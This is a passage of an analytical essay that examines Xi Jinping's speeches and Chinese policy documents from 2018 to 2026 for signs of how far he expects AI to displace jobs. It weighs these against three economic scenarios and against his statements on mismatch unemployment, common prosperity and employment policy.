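# What Xi Jinping's remarks on AI, jobs and social stability show about the economic impact he expects

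## What would show that Xi expects AI to transform the economy?

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018 as a source of growth, a tool of government and occasionally a problem for employment. Economists disagree about how much human work AI will replace, and political leaders have to plan pensions, schools and growth before the question is settled. Xi's speeches, and the policies the Communist Party and government have adopted under him, give some evidence of which outcome he is planning for. The evidence is indirect because he speaks mostly to Party officials, uses the Party's set phrases and seldom makes forecasts.

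### Xi's position and the reach of his words

The Party stands above the Chinese government. The Party leader outranks the government counterpart at every level down to the small town, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Xi is also state president, but that post carries limited responsibilities. His power comes from leading the Party and commanding the armed forces. The premier, Li Qiang, ranks second in the Party and runs the State Council, China's cabinet. Both men sit on the Politburo, which has about two dozen senior leaders, and on its seven-member Standing Committee, which makes the top decisions. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee called on all members to rally more closely around a leadership with Xi at its core, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*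 (2026).

In *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2022) described to a US congressional commission how a leader's remark becomes policy. Speeches by the top leaders define the "spirit" of a policy. The Central Committee and the State Council then write directives that formalise it, and ministries and local governments add the detail. Some directives forbid, some endorse, and others are deliberately ambiguous. Ang finds that leaders use these "gray" directives when they face a new problem and do not yet know the answer. Vague language about AI and jobs could therefore come from uncertainty. Officials read the speeches and directives closely because their careers depend on interpreting them correctly. The South China Morning Post reports in *China's Communist Party orders cells to make Xi Jinping Thought a priority* that the Central Committee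 has ordered Party cells across the country to hold regular sessions on Xi's speeches and instructions.

Officials may read Xi's words closely and still not follow them. In a January 2026 speech, which the Party published that October, Xi complained that officials fail to apply some directives and misapply others, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). A failed local programme is therefore poor evidence of what Xi wanted.

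Small changes of wording can matter a great deal because Party leaders announce decisions through fixed formulas, called *tifa*, which subordinates repeat word for word to show support. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, gives an example from 2013, when the leadership changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Wang judges a formula by where it appears, who issued it and whether others take it up, rather than by how often one document repeats it. Wang therefore rejects the inference some analysts drew from the 2022 Party Congress report, that security had gained on other policies because the word "security" appeared 91 times, up from 54 in the previous report. By the same standard, a new stock phrase about AI and jobs that officials repeated down the hierarchy would mean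 much more than Xi saying "employment" ten times in a speech on AI.

### The kinds of text

Much of the record consists of readouts, the summaries that the state news agency Xinhua issues after a meeting or speech. The most important for AI come from Politburo study sessions. According to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the members take up one subject about every six weeks, an outside expert lectures, and Xi gives a speech. AI was the subject in October 2018 and April 2025. Xinhua paraphrases and shortens the speech, so people can interpret it in opposite ways. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, the researcher Kristy Loke took the emphasis on applications to mean that China hopes to win its contest with the United States through adoption rather than a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI),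 AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided it has economic uses and basic safety mechanisms. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the readout mentions neither AGI nor large language models, and called it "one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking.

A fuller version sometimes follows in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, which CSIS's *Original Source* rates as highly authoritative on official ideology. When Xi met private entrepreneurs in February 2025, Xinhua published excerpts at the time and Qiushi printed the "main part" of the speech six months later, according to Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025). Such a text is the best public evidence of what Xi tells people at home, but he may have taken the position years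 before the printing date, which shows when the leadership wanted officials to study it. Zhou (2021) found that Xi had supplied the lead article of every issue since the start of 2019, and that the one for New Year 2021 was a speech four years old. Zheng (2019), in *Xi Jinping speech from six years ago resurfaces*, quoted an observer who believed that the decision to revive another old speech had come directly from Xi or his office.

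Some of Xi's public speeches are published in full at once, such as his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (*Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, *Global Times*, 2026). The wording is certain, but Xi was hosting an international audience and had reason to sound encouraging. He also issues letters, which officials treat as guidance. The China Media Project reports that his reply to pupils at a Hong Kong school reached the front page of the *People's Daily*, and that many people took it as a pointer for patriotic education in the city. But a congratulatory letter to a conference is usually short and ceremonial, so it is better evidence that Xi approves of a subject than of what he expects from it.

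Party and State Council documents are more binding than Xi's speeches but reflect his own views less directly. According to Wang, a Party Congress report goes through several thousand suggested revisions. ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* explains that the report formally belongs to the outgoing Central Committee, and Xi delivers it on the committee's behalf. Xi is further removed from State Council papers. In October 2026 the council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment that include measures to mitigate job displacement and to adapt income distribution to AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The guidelines are good evidence that the government takes the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that Xi would describe it in the same terms. Wang notes that even Xi's speeches can come from a drafting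 team and go through rounds of comment, so "Xi's own words" can only mean words that he delivered or signed.

### Four terms

*Labour displacement* is the loss of jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not new jobs replace them. It can happen without raising unemployment. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI starts to compete with the workers it can substitute for once its productivity passes a threshold. Their wages then fall as AI gets cheaper, no matter how many of them have moved to other work, while the wages of workers needed for AI production rise faster than GDP.

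*Structural mismatch* means that jobs go unfilled while people are unemployed, because the workers' skills, locations or expectations don't fit the jobs. For example, a shipyard may be short of welders in a city with thousands of jobless graduates. Training and relocation can fix a mismatch, but they do little good if the vacancies disappear. A speaker who blames unemployment on mismatch is therefore assuming that the jobs exist.

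*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If α is capital's share of income, then

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth.

If output grows by 5 per cent, capital grows by 6 per cent, the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent and α is one half, capital contributes 3 percentage points of growth and labour subtracts half a point, which leaves 2.5 points for TFP. TFP is easy to miss in English versions of Xi's speeches. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the first AI readout calls it "the productivity of all factors", which Xi wanted AI to raise.

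The term *transformative AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. AI can meet Karnofsky's more detailed definition in any of three ways. It would qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages worldwide. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a transition, or if an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main driver of one.

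A leader could therefore expect AI to transform the economy through science without expecting most people to lose their jobs. The threshold for "transformative AI" is also far higher than the term suggests. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, which he wrote because readers kept confusing the two.

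### Three expectations

Economists still differ widely on how much AI will change the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys work ranging from Daron Acemoglu's modest estimates of near-term productivity gains to scenarios by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. A well-advised leader could hold any of three expectations, each of which roughly matches a scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

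On the productivity-tool view, AI raises output per worker while most people keep working. In the matching scenario, AI complements human thought indefinitely. Output rises, but scarce human input limits the increase, and inequality rises at first, then falls back towards its earlier level.

A leader might instead expect a disruptive shock that the economy can absorb, as it absorbed earlier mechanisation. In the closest modelled scenario, AI takes over some essential tasks completely and workers move to the remaining tasks, where labour is scarce and well paid. The model describes this end state but not the years of transition, when the political problems would arise.

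The last expectation is that AI replaces most human labour. In that scenario, growth accelerates, but the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and people stop benefiting from the growth unless governments intervene.

The table lists what a leader who held each view would probably say and commit to. The entries are inferences from the logic of each view.

| | Productivity tool | Absorbable shock | Replacement of most labour |
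|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of unemployment named | Weak demand or mismatch; AI appears as a creator of jobs | AI, for particular trades, with mechanisation as the precedent | AI, as the main and lasting cause |
| Scale | Tasks within jobs | Whole occupations or regions | Most jobs or most wages |
| Timing | Gradual, with no date | A transition that ends | No return to earlier employment levels |
| Remedies | Skills and wider use of AI | Retraining, job-matching, slower adoption in exposed trades | Income and standing that do not depend on a job |
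| Growth target | Near the recent rate | Near it, perhaps lower for some years | Well above it |
| Pensions | Longer working lives, financed from wages | Early retirement for displaced workers, for a time | Finance from capital or AI earnings |
| Education | AI literacy, more engineers | Places moved to growing trades | Schooling less tied to employment |
| Income support | Ordinary unemployment insurance | Larger but temporary help | Permanent payments to people of working age |

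### Which signs separate them

The clearest verbal sign is whether a speaker who acknowledges job losses also promises new work, as someone who expects a shock would. Someone who expects replacement has to drop that promise. Xi used the language of an absorbable shock in his speech to the entrepreneurs. He granted that the technological revolution was hitting some traditional firms hard, but called the private sector's difficulties "local rather than overall" and "temporary rather than long-term". He was talking about companies, but if he applied the same phrases to workers, that would be strong evidence for the middle column.

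Commitments on pensions and income support best distinguish the views. A state that expects too few workers has good reason to keep people in work longer. If it expects too little work, doing so would only delay paying their pensions, and it would also have to find money other than contributions from wages. A growth target far above the recent rate would be hard to explain unless the government expected some transformation, including the kind that comes through science and leaves employment unchanged. An ordinary target is weaker evidence against that expectation, because a cautious government may promise only what it is sure to deliver.

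Several phrases that sound momentous fit all three columns. In the 2018 readout, Xi credits AI with a "major and profound influence" on the economy and society, and in the 2025 readout he says it is "profoundly changing" how people produce and live. But in Shanghai in 2026 he said that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each "profoundly reshaped" work and life, and most people still had jobs after those changes. The phrase "scientific and technological revolution" is no more specific. The 2025 readout also mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" but doesn't name any, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina forum. Xi's description of AI as a "trusted tool" doesn't show how much economic change he expects either, because the passage is about security and human control, and a fully controlled machine can still replace a worker.

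Targets for adopting AI have the same weakness, because firms may use it to help their staff or to replace them. In *China's next five-year bet*, the Berlin institute MERICS suggests productivity per worker in each industry as a better measure of whether the policy works. Employment figures would still be needed alongside it, because productivity per worker rises when output grows but also when a firm dismisses half its workforce and produces as much as before.

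Retraining is ambiguous for a different reason. A government that expected AI to replace workers in twenty years would probably still retrain people now, and its next five-year plan might look much like one written by a government expecting a passing shock. Longer commitments, such as those on schooling and pensions, are better evidence because a child who starts school in 2026 will look for work in the early 2040s, and a worker who is thirty today will draw a pension in the late 2050s.

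## What has Xi said about AI and jobs since 2018?

Xi has rarely connected AI with employment, and he has not done so recently. Twelve of the thirteen texts in the table below mention AI, and the other, from a G20 summit in 2018, refers only to a new industrial revolution. In two of the twelve, both addressed to international audiences in the autumn of 2018, he treats employment as an issue that new technology raises. In the other ten, he either doesn't mention employment or discusses it in a separate part of the text.

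The thirteen are only part of what he has said. In the weeks around the Politburo's AI session in April 2025, he also spoke at the centenary of China's trade unions, toured Shanghai and Henan, and chaired a meeting on the next five-year plan, according to a study pack for officials, Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2025). He may have said more about AI and work on occasions like these. He also discussed employment at length in speeches in 2021 and 2024 that were mainly about other subjects than AI.

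| Date | Occasion | Kind of text | AI's economic effect | Does employment appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Sept 2018 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Letter | New momentum for development | Yes, among AI's "new issues" |
| 31 Oct 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout | A leap in productivity | No |
| 17 Nov 2018 | APEC business summit, Port Moresby | Speech | A source of growth, with other technologies | Yes, as a challenge raised by new technology |
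| 30 Nov 2018 | G20 summit, Buenos Aires | Speech | AI not named; a new industrial revolution will reshape society | Yes, as job training |
| 20 June 2024 | World Intelligence Expo, Tianjin | Letter | "Profound impact" on the economy and civilisation | No |
| 25 Apr 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout | Better old industries, new industries, faster science | No |
| 10–11 Dec 2025 | Central Economic Work Conference | Readout | Part of an innovation drive | Yes, as a separate task |
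| 31 Dec 2025 | New Year address | Speech | Innovation feeds new productive forces | Only the rights of workers in new kinds of job, separately |
| 20 Jan 2026 | Central Party School | Qiushi text | New ways of producing, living, learning and working | No |
| 30 Jan 2026 | Politburo study session on future industries | Qiushi text | AI in robots as a new source of growth | No |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Speech | "New engine" of world growth | No |
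| 18 Nov 2026 | APEC business summit, Shenzhen | Speech | Innovation turned into growth | Not in the passages on AI |
| 19 Nov 2026 | APEC leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Speech | Engine of innovation-driven growth | Yes, under a separate heading |

### Employment as an international question

In a letter to the 2018 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi wrote that AI had raised "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries needed to discuss them together, according to Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018). The Chinese word for "issues", *keti*, is fairly neutral and can mean a research topic as well as a problem. Xi didn't say whether he expected AI to create or destroy jobs. Most of the letter is about AI's benefits. In the fuller English version from Shanghai's economic commission, SHEITC's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018),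 he also expects AI to improve public services and city management.

Two months later, Xi came closer to describing a conflict. He was speaking to executives in Papua New Guinea at a summit of APEC, the Pacific Rim forum for economic cooperation. In *Jointly Charting a Course Toward a Brighter Future* (2018), he said AI, big data and 3D printing had moved from science fiction into daily life. Later in the speech, he said the new technological revolution had made the balance between capital and labour, and between technology and employment, "a common challenge for the international community".

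The English translation is somewhat stronger than what Xi said in Chinese. He called the *relationship* between technology and employment a common *keti*, the same neutral word as in the letter, and the translators supplied "balance" and "challenge". He predicted that the gap between rich and poor countries would widen if governments handled the matter badly, but he did not warn of unemployment.

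On 30 November 2018, in his speech *Look Beyond the Horizon and Steer the World Economy*, Xi told the G20 leaders that a new industrial revolution would "reshape human society in profound ways". He asked governments to watch for the risks of new technologies and suggested that the G20 study their use and effects. He also asked governments to take education and *jiuye peixun* seriously. The Chinese term is officially translated as "vocational training" but literally means "employment training", so he did propose a remedy for workers. He didn't name AI, so the remedy applies to digital technology in general.

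Xi made all these remarks to foreign audiences within eleven weeks. The organisers in Papua New Guinea had chosen "Inclusion in the Age of Disruption" as their theme, which made a remark about work likely. Xi and his drafters were clearly aware of the question of AI and jobs by 2018 and willing to raise it abroad. It is much harder to tell what answer they expected, since he never said how many jobs were at stake or whether others would replace them.

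### Productivity at home

Between the letter and the APEC speech, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI. The readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), overlaps a good deal with the letter but omits employment. The letter listed law, security, employment, ethics and government, while the readout includes a call for research on "legal, ethical, and social issues". Employment may be one of the social issues, but an official reading the text would have had no particular reason to think so.

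Xi wanted AI to bring a "comprehensive leap ahead in productivity". He said that the economy had moved from high-speed to "high-quality" growth and urgently needed innovations such as AI to add to its wealth and strength. On work, he said that AI should enter people's daily work and make it more intelligent. He also wanted more AI in medicine, elder care and domestic service, which all employ many people. The readout presents this as better service for the public and does not mention the carers and cleaners.

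In DigiChina's translation, Xi also describes an "intelligent" economy marked by data, human-machine cooperation, the merging of different fields and shared innovation. He repeated the last three almost unchanged in Shanghai in July 2026. Human-machine cooperation implies that people keep working, and it is the most consistent sign in his remarks on AI that he sees it as a productivity tool. But AI changed enormously between 2018 and 2026, so drafters may just be carrying the description over from one speech to the next.

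For several years AI was also only one promising industry among many. Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress named it as one of seven new growth engines, alongside new materials and environmental protection (quoted in Yang 2024, *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*). Yang, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, sorts Xi's statements on AI under strategic opportunity, the empowering effect of technology, ethical norms and protecting people's livelihoods. Employment could come under livelihoods, but Yang doesn't give it its own heading.

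Xi used grander language in a June 2024 letter to the World Intelligence Expo in Tianjin. He predicted that AI would have a "profound impact" on the world economy and on "the progress of human civilization", according to *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). He also discussed "new quality productive forces", his term since 2023 for growth led by innovation, and combining AI with the real economy, but again did not mention jobs.

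The second AI session, in April 2025, put more emphasis on science. In CSET's translation of the readout, Xi wants AI to lead "a paradigm shift in scientific research" and to speed up breakthroughs in every field. This is the closest his remarks on AI come to Karnofsky's route to transformation through science. But he also asked for a steady supply of highly trained people, so he doesn't seem to expect AI to replace human scientists.

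Xi asked for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with the risks he called "unprecedented" at that session. None of these would do much for a clerk whose employer had replaced her with software, which suggests that he mainly had other dangers in mind. I give this more weight than the absence of the word "employment", since a summary can easily omit a word.

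### The "epoch-making" speech

The strongest claim attributed to Xi about AI's importance is weakly sourced. According to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the South China Morning Post, Xi told ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School on 20 January 2026 that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation". He reportedly also compared AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet. An undated Chinese commentary by Zhao gives the phrase as *huashidai jishu biange* and lists the precedents as steam, electricity and the internet.

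The official texts do not support this. The English readout, Xinhua's *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), does not mention AI. In the state television report reproduced in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi tells officials to watch "key factors" such as the international situation and the new technological revolution. In the lengthy version Qiushi printed on 30 April, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), Xi mentions AI once, in a passage that does not use the term "epoch-making" or refer to the steam engine.

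The press report has some value, because the Qiushi text contains another remark it quotes, Xi's warning to officials not to rush blindly into new industries and abandon old ones. The journal's editors may have cut the more dramatic phrase, "epoch-making", or the newspaper may have taken it from another speech. Unless an official text containing the phrase turns up, it is poor evidence of what Xi thinks.

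In the passage that Qiushi did print, Xi said that the technological revolution represented by AI was creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working. He said it had helped development in many respects and had also brought some "latent dangers" (*qianzai yinhuan*), which he didn't identify.

In January 2026 Xi listed working separately from producing, which makes this one of the few places where he plainly told officials that AI is changing how people work. In official English versions of his remarks, "work" is often the translator's choice. The English versions of the 2018 letter and the 2026 Shanghai speech describe technology changing "work and life", but the Chinese refers to ways of *producing* and living. SHEITC translated the same words in the letter as "production and lifestyle".

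His next example of a changing situation was China's shift from a growing population to a shrinking one, with fewer children and more old people. Xi said that such factors are closely connected but didn't explain how. He may have meant that machines could make up for missing workers, in which case AI would help. He may equally have been thinking of the strain on a society that has to age and adapt to new technology at the same time. The speech was mostly about other things. Trivium China took its main message to be that top officials should focus on manufacturing (*Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing*, 2026).

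Xi named AI in the January speech, but the English summary issued the same day left it out. The readouts of October 2018 and April 2025 could likewise have left out remarks about employment, so neither one shows that he didn't discuss the subject.

Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", and Qiushi later published Xi's speech as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). He listed embodied AI, which controls robots or other physical bodies, among the technologies that should become new sources of growth. Robots compete with factory and warehouse workers about as directly as any form of AI could, and Xi described future industries as disruptive. But the new risks he named were technology getting out of control, breaches of ethics and the misuse of data. He was evidently willing to discuss serious harm from new technology with his colleagues, so a general reluctance to criticize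 it can't explain why he left out job losses.

### Growth under one heading, jobs under another

Recent texts that mention both AI and employment usually discuss them in separate places. In December 2025, the Central Economic Work Conference, which sets economic policy for the coming year, adopted eight tasks. The readout, reprinted in Beijing Institute of Technology's *2026年1月、2月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), lists AI Plus, the government's programme for spreading AI through every sector, under the second task, innovation. Jobs for graduates and migrant workers come under the seventh, livelihoods.

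Employment comes first in that conference's list of four things to stabilise, ahead of businesses, markets and expectations, but the readout does not present AI as a reason why it needs stabilising. Xinhua attributes the tasks to "the meeting", so their arrangement is better evidence of how the leadership divides up its work than of Xi's own thinking.

Xi's own speeches from those months also discuss technology and jobs separately. Addressing the Central Committee in October 2025, he gave new quality productive forces a more prominent place in the next five-year plan without naming AI, and put employment first among the public's needs, according to the same collection from the Beijing Institute of Technology. In his New Year address, which Bloomberg's *Xi touts China's AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025) reported as a celebration, he praised China's competing AI models and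 its progress in chips. Later in the address, he mentioned better protection for workers in new forms of employment, a category that includes delivery riders, but he didn't connect this with AI.

Xi's speech at APEC in November 2026, which China hosted, can be compared with his speech to the same forum eight years earlier. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he told executives that factory and farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery proved that China is a "super-sized innovation testing ground". People now earn their living from factory work, farming, driving and delivery, but Xi was trying to attract investment and described the technologies as future drivers of growth.

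The next day, in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (2026), he told the other leaders about four "pillars" of cooperation. The third, innovation, treats the digital economy and AI as engines of growth. Under the fourth, development, he asked members to "facilitate employment and the development of vocational skills", and called for programmes for healthy ageing and support for women's economic empowerment. AI and employment came under separate pillars, whereas in 2018 he had put technology and employment in one sentence.

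Xi kept AI and employment apart when he addressed the region's leaders, even though the State Council's General Office had issued public guidelines covering both only a month before the Shenzhen meetings. The separation is limited evidence of his views, because Chinese policy speeches follow the division of labour between ministries, and AI and employment belong to different ones.

### Steam, electricity and the internet

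Xi made his fullest historical comparison at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he said that the steam engine "heralded the industrial civilization", electricity lit up modern society and the internet connected the world. He said each had enabled "a giant leap in economic and social development", then turned to AI and the new technological revolution.

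Xi compares AI with three earlier technologies, including steam and the internet, but doesn't rank them, so he is committed only to an effect as large as the smallest of the three. The comparison with steam, taken literally, meets the definition of transformative AI. The internet changed a great deal, but few people would say that it changed as much as industrialisation did. The Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), is no more specific. It says that every technological revolution has deeply restructured how people produce and live, and has pushed development sharply upwards.

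Electricity is an ambiguous precedent too. An executive at the Chinese AI company MiniMax told China Daily (2026) that AI would become like water, electricity or coal. He meant that it would be everywhere, and he saw the current wave more as a spread into ordinary life than as a technological leap. Someone could sincerely make this comparison while expecting every office and workshop to use AI with much the same people working in them.

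Xi used the stock phrase "technological revolution" at the G20 in 2018 without naming AI. The wording around the phrase has since changed, and Wang's work on Party formulas suggests that such changes deserve attention. At APEC in 2018, Xi described the revolution as still "in the making". In January 2026 he said it was advancing through accelerating breakthroughs, and by July he said AI was moving "at a staggering speed". His description of the consequences has barely changed. In both 2018 and 2025, he said AI was profoundly changing how people produce and live. Xi seems to have revised his view of how fast the technology is advancing, but not, at least publicly, his view of what it will do to the economy.

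In Shanghai, Xi gave only one figure for AI's economic weight. He put the core industries of China's smart economy at no less than 1 trillion yuan. That is roughly 0.7 per cent of China's total output for 2025, which he had put at about 140 trillion yuan in his New Year address, and the share is lower if the trillion is sales rather than value added. The figure suggests that AI's economic weight is still small, but it is a poor guide to what he expects eventually, because most of the gain from a general technology would appear in the industries that use it.

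Xi also listed the questions he thought AI raises, including how people should get along with thinking machines, how to keep decisions safe when algorithms take part in them, how to deal with ethical challenges and how to share the benefits when the divide keeps widening. He wanted AI to stay under human control and called for constantly improving the measures against losing it. The only training he offered was 5,000 places for people from developing countries over five years. His 2018 letter to the same conference had included employment among AI's new issues, but he left it out when he went through the issues in person eight years later, with far more capable systems in use.

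Xi used the comparison with steam only to make a point about growth. He didn't say that new trades replaced old ones, though this would have been a natural place to do so. Nor did he mention the weavers and coachmen, or how long it took for their successors to find better work. Because people still had work after all three changes, his precedents count mildly against an expectation that AI will replace most labour, but they are compatible with either of the other two views.

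## What does Xi say causes unemployment and inequality?

Xi explains unemployment and inequality most fully in two speeches, and he does not name AI in either. In August 2021 he spoke to the Party's Central Financial and Economic Commission about common prosperity, his programme for narrowing gaps in income and wealth by stages up to mid-century. There he treats new technology as one of several causes of trouble. In May 2024 he spoke to the Politburo about employment and said the main problem is a mismatch between workers and jobs.

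### New technology and common prosperity

In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, Xi (2022) first argues that a fairer distribution of income would help the economy. He says high-quality development needs capable workers, so China can raise total factor productivity only by raising incomes and improving people's skills. He then describes countries where the middle class has collapsed and populism has surged, and admits that China has large gaps between town and country and between regions. He turns to technology only after making these points. He says the latest technological revolution has pushed the economy forward but has also "exerted a profound impact on employment and income distribution", including some negative effects that China must deal with.

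He doesn't say which jobs or whose incomes have suffered, and he turns to defining common prosperity in the next paragraph. The Chinese text, which CSIS prints beside an English translation, is just as brief.

Xi was describing something that had already happened by the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He was probably thinking of online shopping, delivery platforms and factory automation, so the remark is weak evidence that he expected AI to put people out of work. It does show that he accepts that new technology can hurt workers and is willing to say so to senior officials at home, whereas his 2018 letter naming employment among AI's issues went to an international conference. He mentioned income distribution as well as employment, which allows for harm that unemployment figures would miss, such as lower pay per trip for a driver who still has work.

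Xi says far more about incomes he considers excessive or improper. He mentions monopoly industries, executives at state firms who raise their own pay in the name of reform, insider dealing, tax evasion and the "disorderly expansion of capital". Much of the inequality he describes therefore comes from misconduct or weak regulation, which a government can correct without slowing technology.

His remedies are also general, and most work through jobs. He wants more spending on education and skills, particularly for children from poor families. He wants graduates, skilled workers, small business owners, and rural migrants with steady city jobs to join a larger middle-income group. The other remedies are taxes and transfers. He calls for a better income tax, tighter management of capital gains, trials of a property tax, wider consumption taxes, and higher basic pensions and subsistence payments.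 The resulting distribution would be shaped like an olive, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

Almost everyone on Xi's list would reach a middle income by working for pay or running a small firm. If machines took over much of that work, fewer people could do so. Xi gives one sentence to raising income from housing, rural land and financial assets, which people could receive without a job, but he doesn't connect this with technology.

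Four months later, Xi told the Central Economic Work Conference that China must first enlarge the cake and then divide it well (Xi 2022, *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China’s Development*). He wanted labour to receive a larger share of income before taxes and transfers, and he told officials to prevent "large-scale unemployment". As a cautionary example, he cited Western economies that had shifted "from the real to the virtual", meaning from industry towards finance. He was worried about losing factories and proposed strengthening industry, small firms and training.

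### Vacant jobs and people without work

Xi gave a speech at the Politburo session in May 2024. Xinhua's readout, translated in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes That Promoting High-Quality and Full Employment* (2024), leaves out much of his account of what was putting pressure on employment. Qiushi published the missing passage that autumn, and an official English version followed in March 2025.

In that version, Xi says that four trends increasingly affect employment and make its "structural" problems more prominent: falling birth rates, an ageing population, uneven population growth and decline between regions, and the digital transformation of the economy (*Advancing High-Quality and Full Employment*, 2025). Digital transformation is the closest he comes to mentioning AI. He says that it worsens the fit between workers and jobs, as the three population trends do, but he doesn't say that it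 reduces the number of jobs. Less than four weeks later, he predicted AI's "profound impact" on the world economy in a letter to the Tianjin expo, so he had not overlooked the technology.

Two of the population trends, falling births and ageing, threaten China with a shortage of workers. Qiushi printed Xi's May 2023 speech on population in its next issue. In that speech, Xi counts a smaller workforce among the harms of a falling population. He says that the workforce is still large enough and that a shrinking population can push the economy towards better rather than merely bigger production. But he still plans for a shortage of workers, and wants to increase the effective supply of labour by keeping participation steady, helping more women to work and gradually raising the retirement age.

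Xi calls the mismatch between the supply of workers and the demand for them China's "primary employment challenge". Some industries are badly short of staff, while some people can't find work. He wants officials to start with "work but nobody to do it" in order to solve "people but no work to do" (a play on words in Chinese). That means finding out why the jobs stay empty and fixing the cause, which would also help the jobseekers.

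Xi blames attitudes as well as a lack of skills. He wants publicity to persuade people that no occupation is worth less than another and that they can do well in humble jobs. On this view, a graduate who refuses factory work is part of the mismatch between workers and jobs, though she may be refusing it because the pay is low.

The argument also has an arithmetical limit. If U people are unemployed and employers have V vacancies, then even perfect matching leaves

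U − V people without work, whenever U is larger than V.

In a city with 10,000 jobseekers and 6,000 vacancies, 4,000 people would still be unemployed after officials had filled every post. That number could fall if filling posts led to more hiring, for example if a shipyard that finally found its welders took on more apprentices and clerks. But somebody would have to create those extra jobs, because matching people to existing vacancies wouldn't be enough.

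China does have shortages of skilled workers. A 2026 commentary on the Huanqiu news site gives ratios of demand to supply of 3.5 to 1 for AI specialists, 5.1 to 1 for new-energy engineers and 5.2 to 1 for technical staff in robotics. These are specialised occupations, though, and the ratios don't show how many posts are open. The economy as a whole looks weaker. According to The Straits Times' *Xi’s AI ambitions collide with China’s fragile employment market*, the World Bank counted about 21 million net new jobs between 2020 and 2024, less than half the number in the previous five years, and youth unemployment stayed just above 15 per cent for the six months to early 2026. Xi's speech gives a much higher figure, an average of 13 million new urban jobs a year since 2012, but the World Bank's total subtracts jobs that disappeared. The newspaper attributes part of the weakness to the long property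 crisis. Mismatch was therefore probably only part of the explanation for unemployment, even before AI had much effect.

### The five points

Xi's programme has five points, the first of which is that economic policy must give priority to jobs. He expects new quality productive forces to create more good jobs, and he wants officials to develop new occupations. He also promises to support labour-intensive industries, which suggests that he doesn't count on advanced industry to employ everyone.

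Under the same point, he tells officials to assess how major policies, major projects and the location of important industries will affect employment. This is the measure in the speech most likely to identify job losses from automation before they happen. An assessor could ask how many drivers a city's robotaxi scheme would replace and how many technicians it would hire. Xi doesn't say what officials should do if they expect a project to cut more jobs than it creates. He wants fiscal, industrial and other policies to work together with employment policy, but he gives the assessors no power to stop a project.

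The State Council took up the idea in its June 2026 employment plan, which requires such assessments for major policies and investment projects. Ouyang Jun of Southwestern University of Finance and Economics called the requirement a significant new signal, according to China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy*. Xi had made a similar but broader demand in January 2026, when he told senior officials to build improvements in people's livelihoods into economic policy as they draw it up.

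The second point is mismatch, for which he prescribes changes to university courses, more vocational education and training throughout working life.

The third concerns people who have the most trouble finding work. Graduates and other young people come first, followed by rural migrants and people who have recently escaped poverty. For older jobseekers, disabled people and the long-term unemployed, Xi wants officials to make good use of "public welfare positions" (government-subsidised jobs for people who can't find other work). He also wants officials to act as soon as they find a household where nobody has a job. Here he accepts that the market will leave some people out, but he still wants to give them work.

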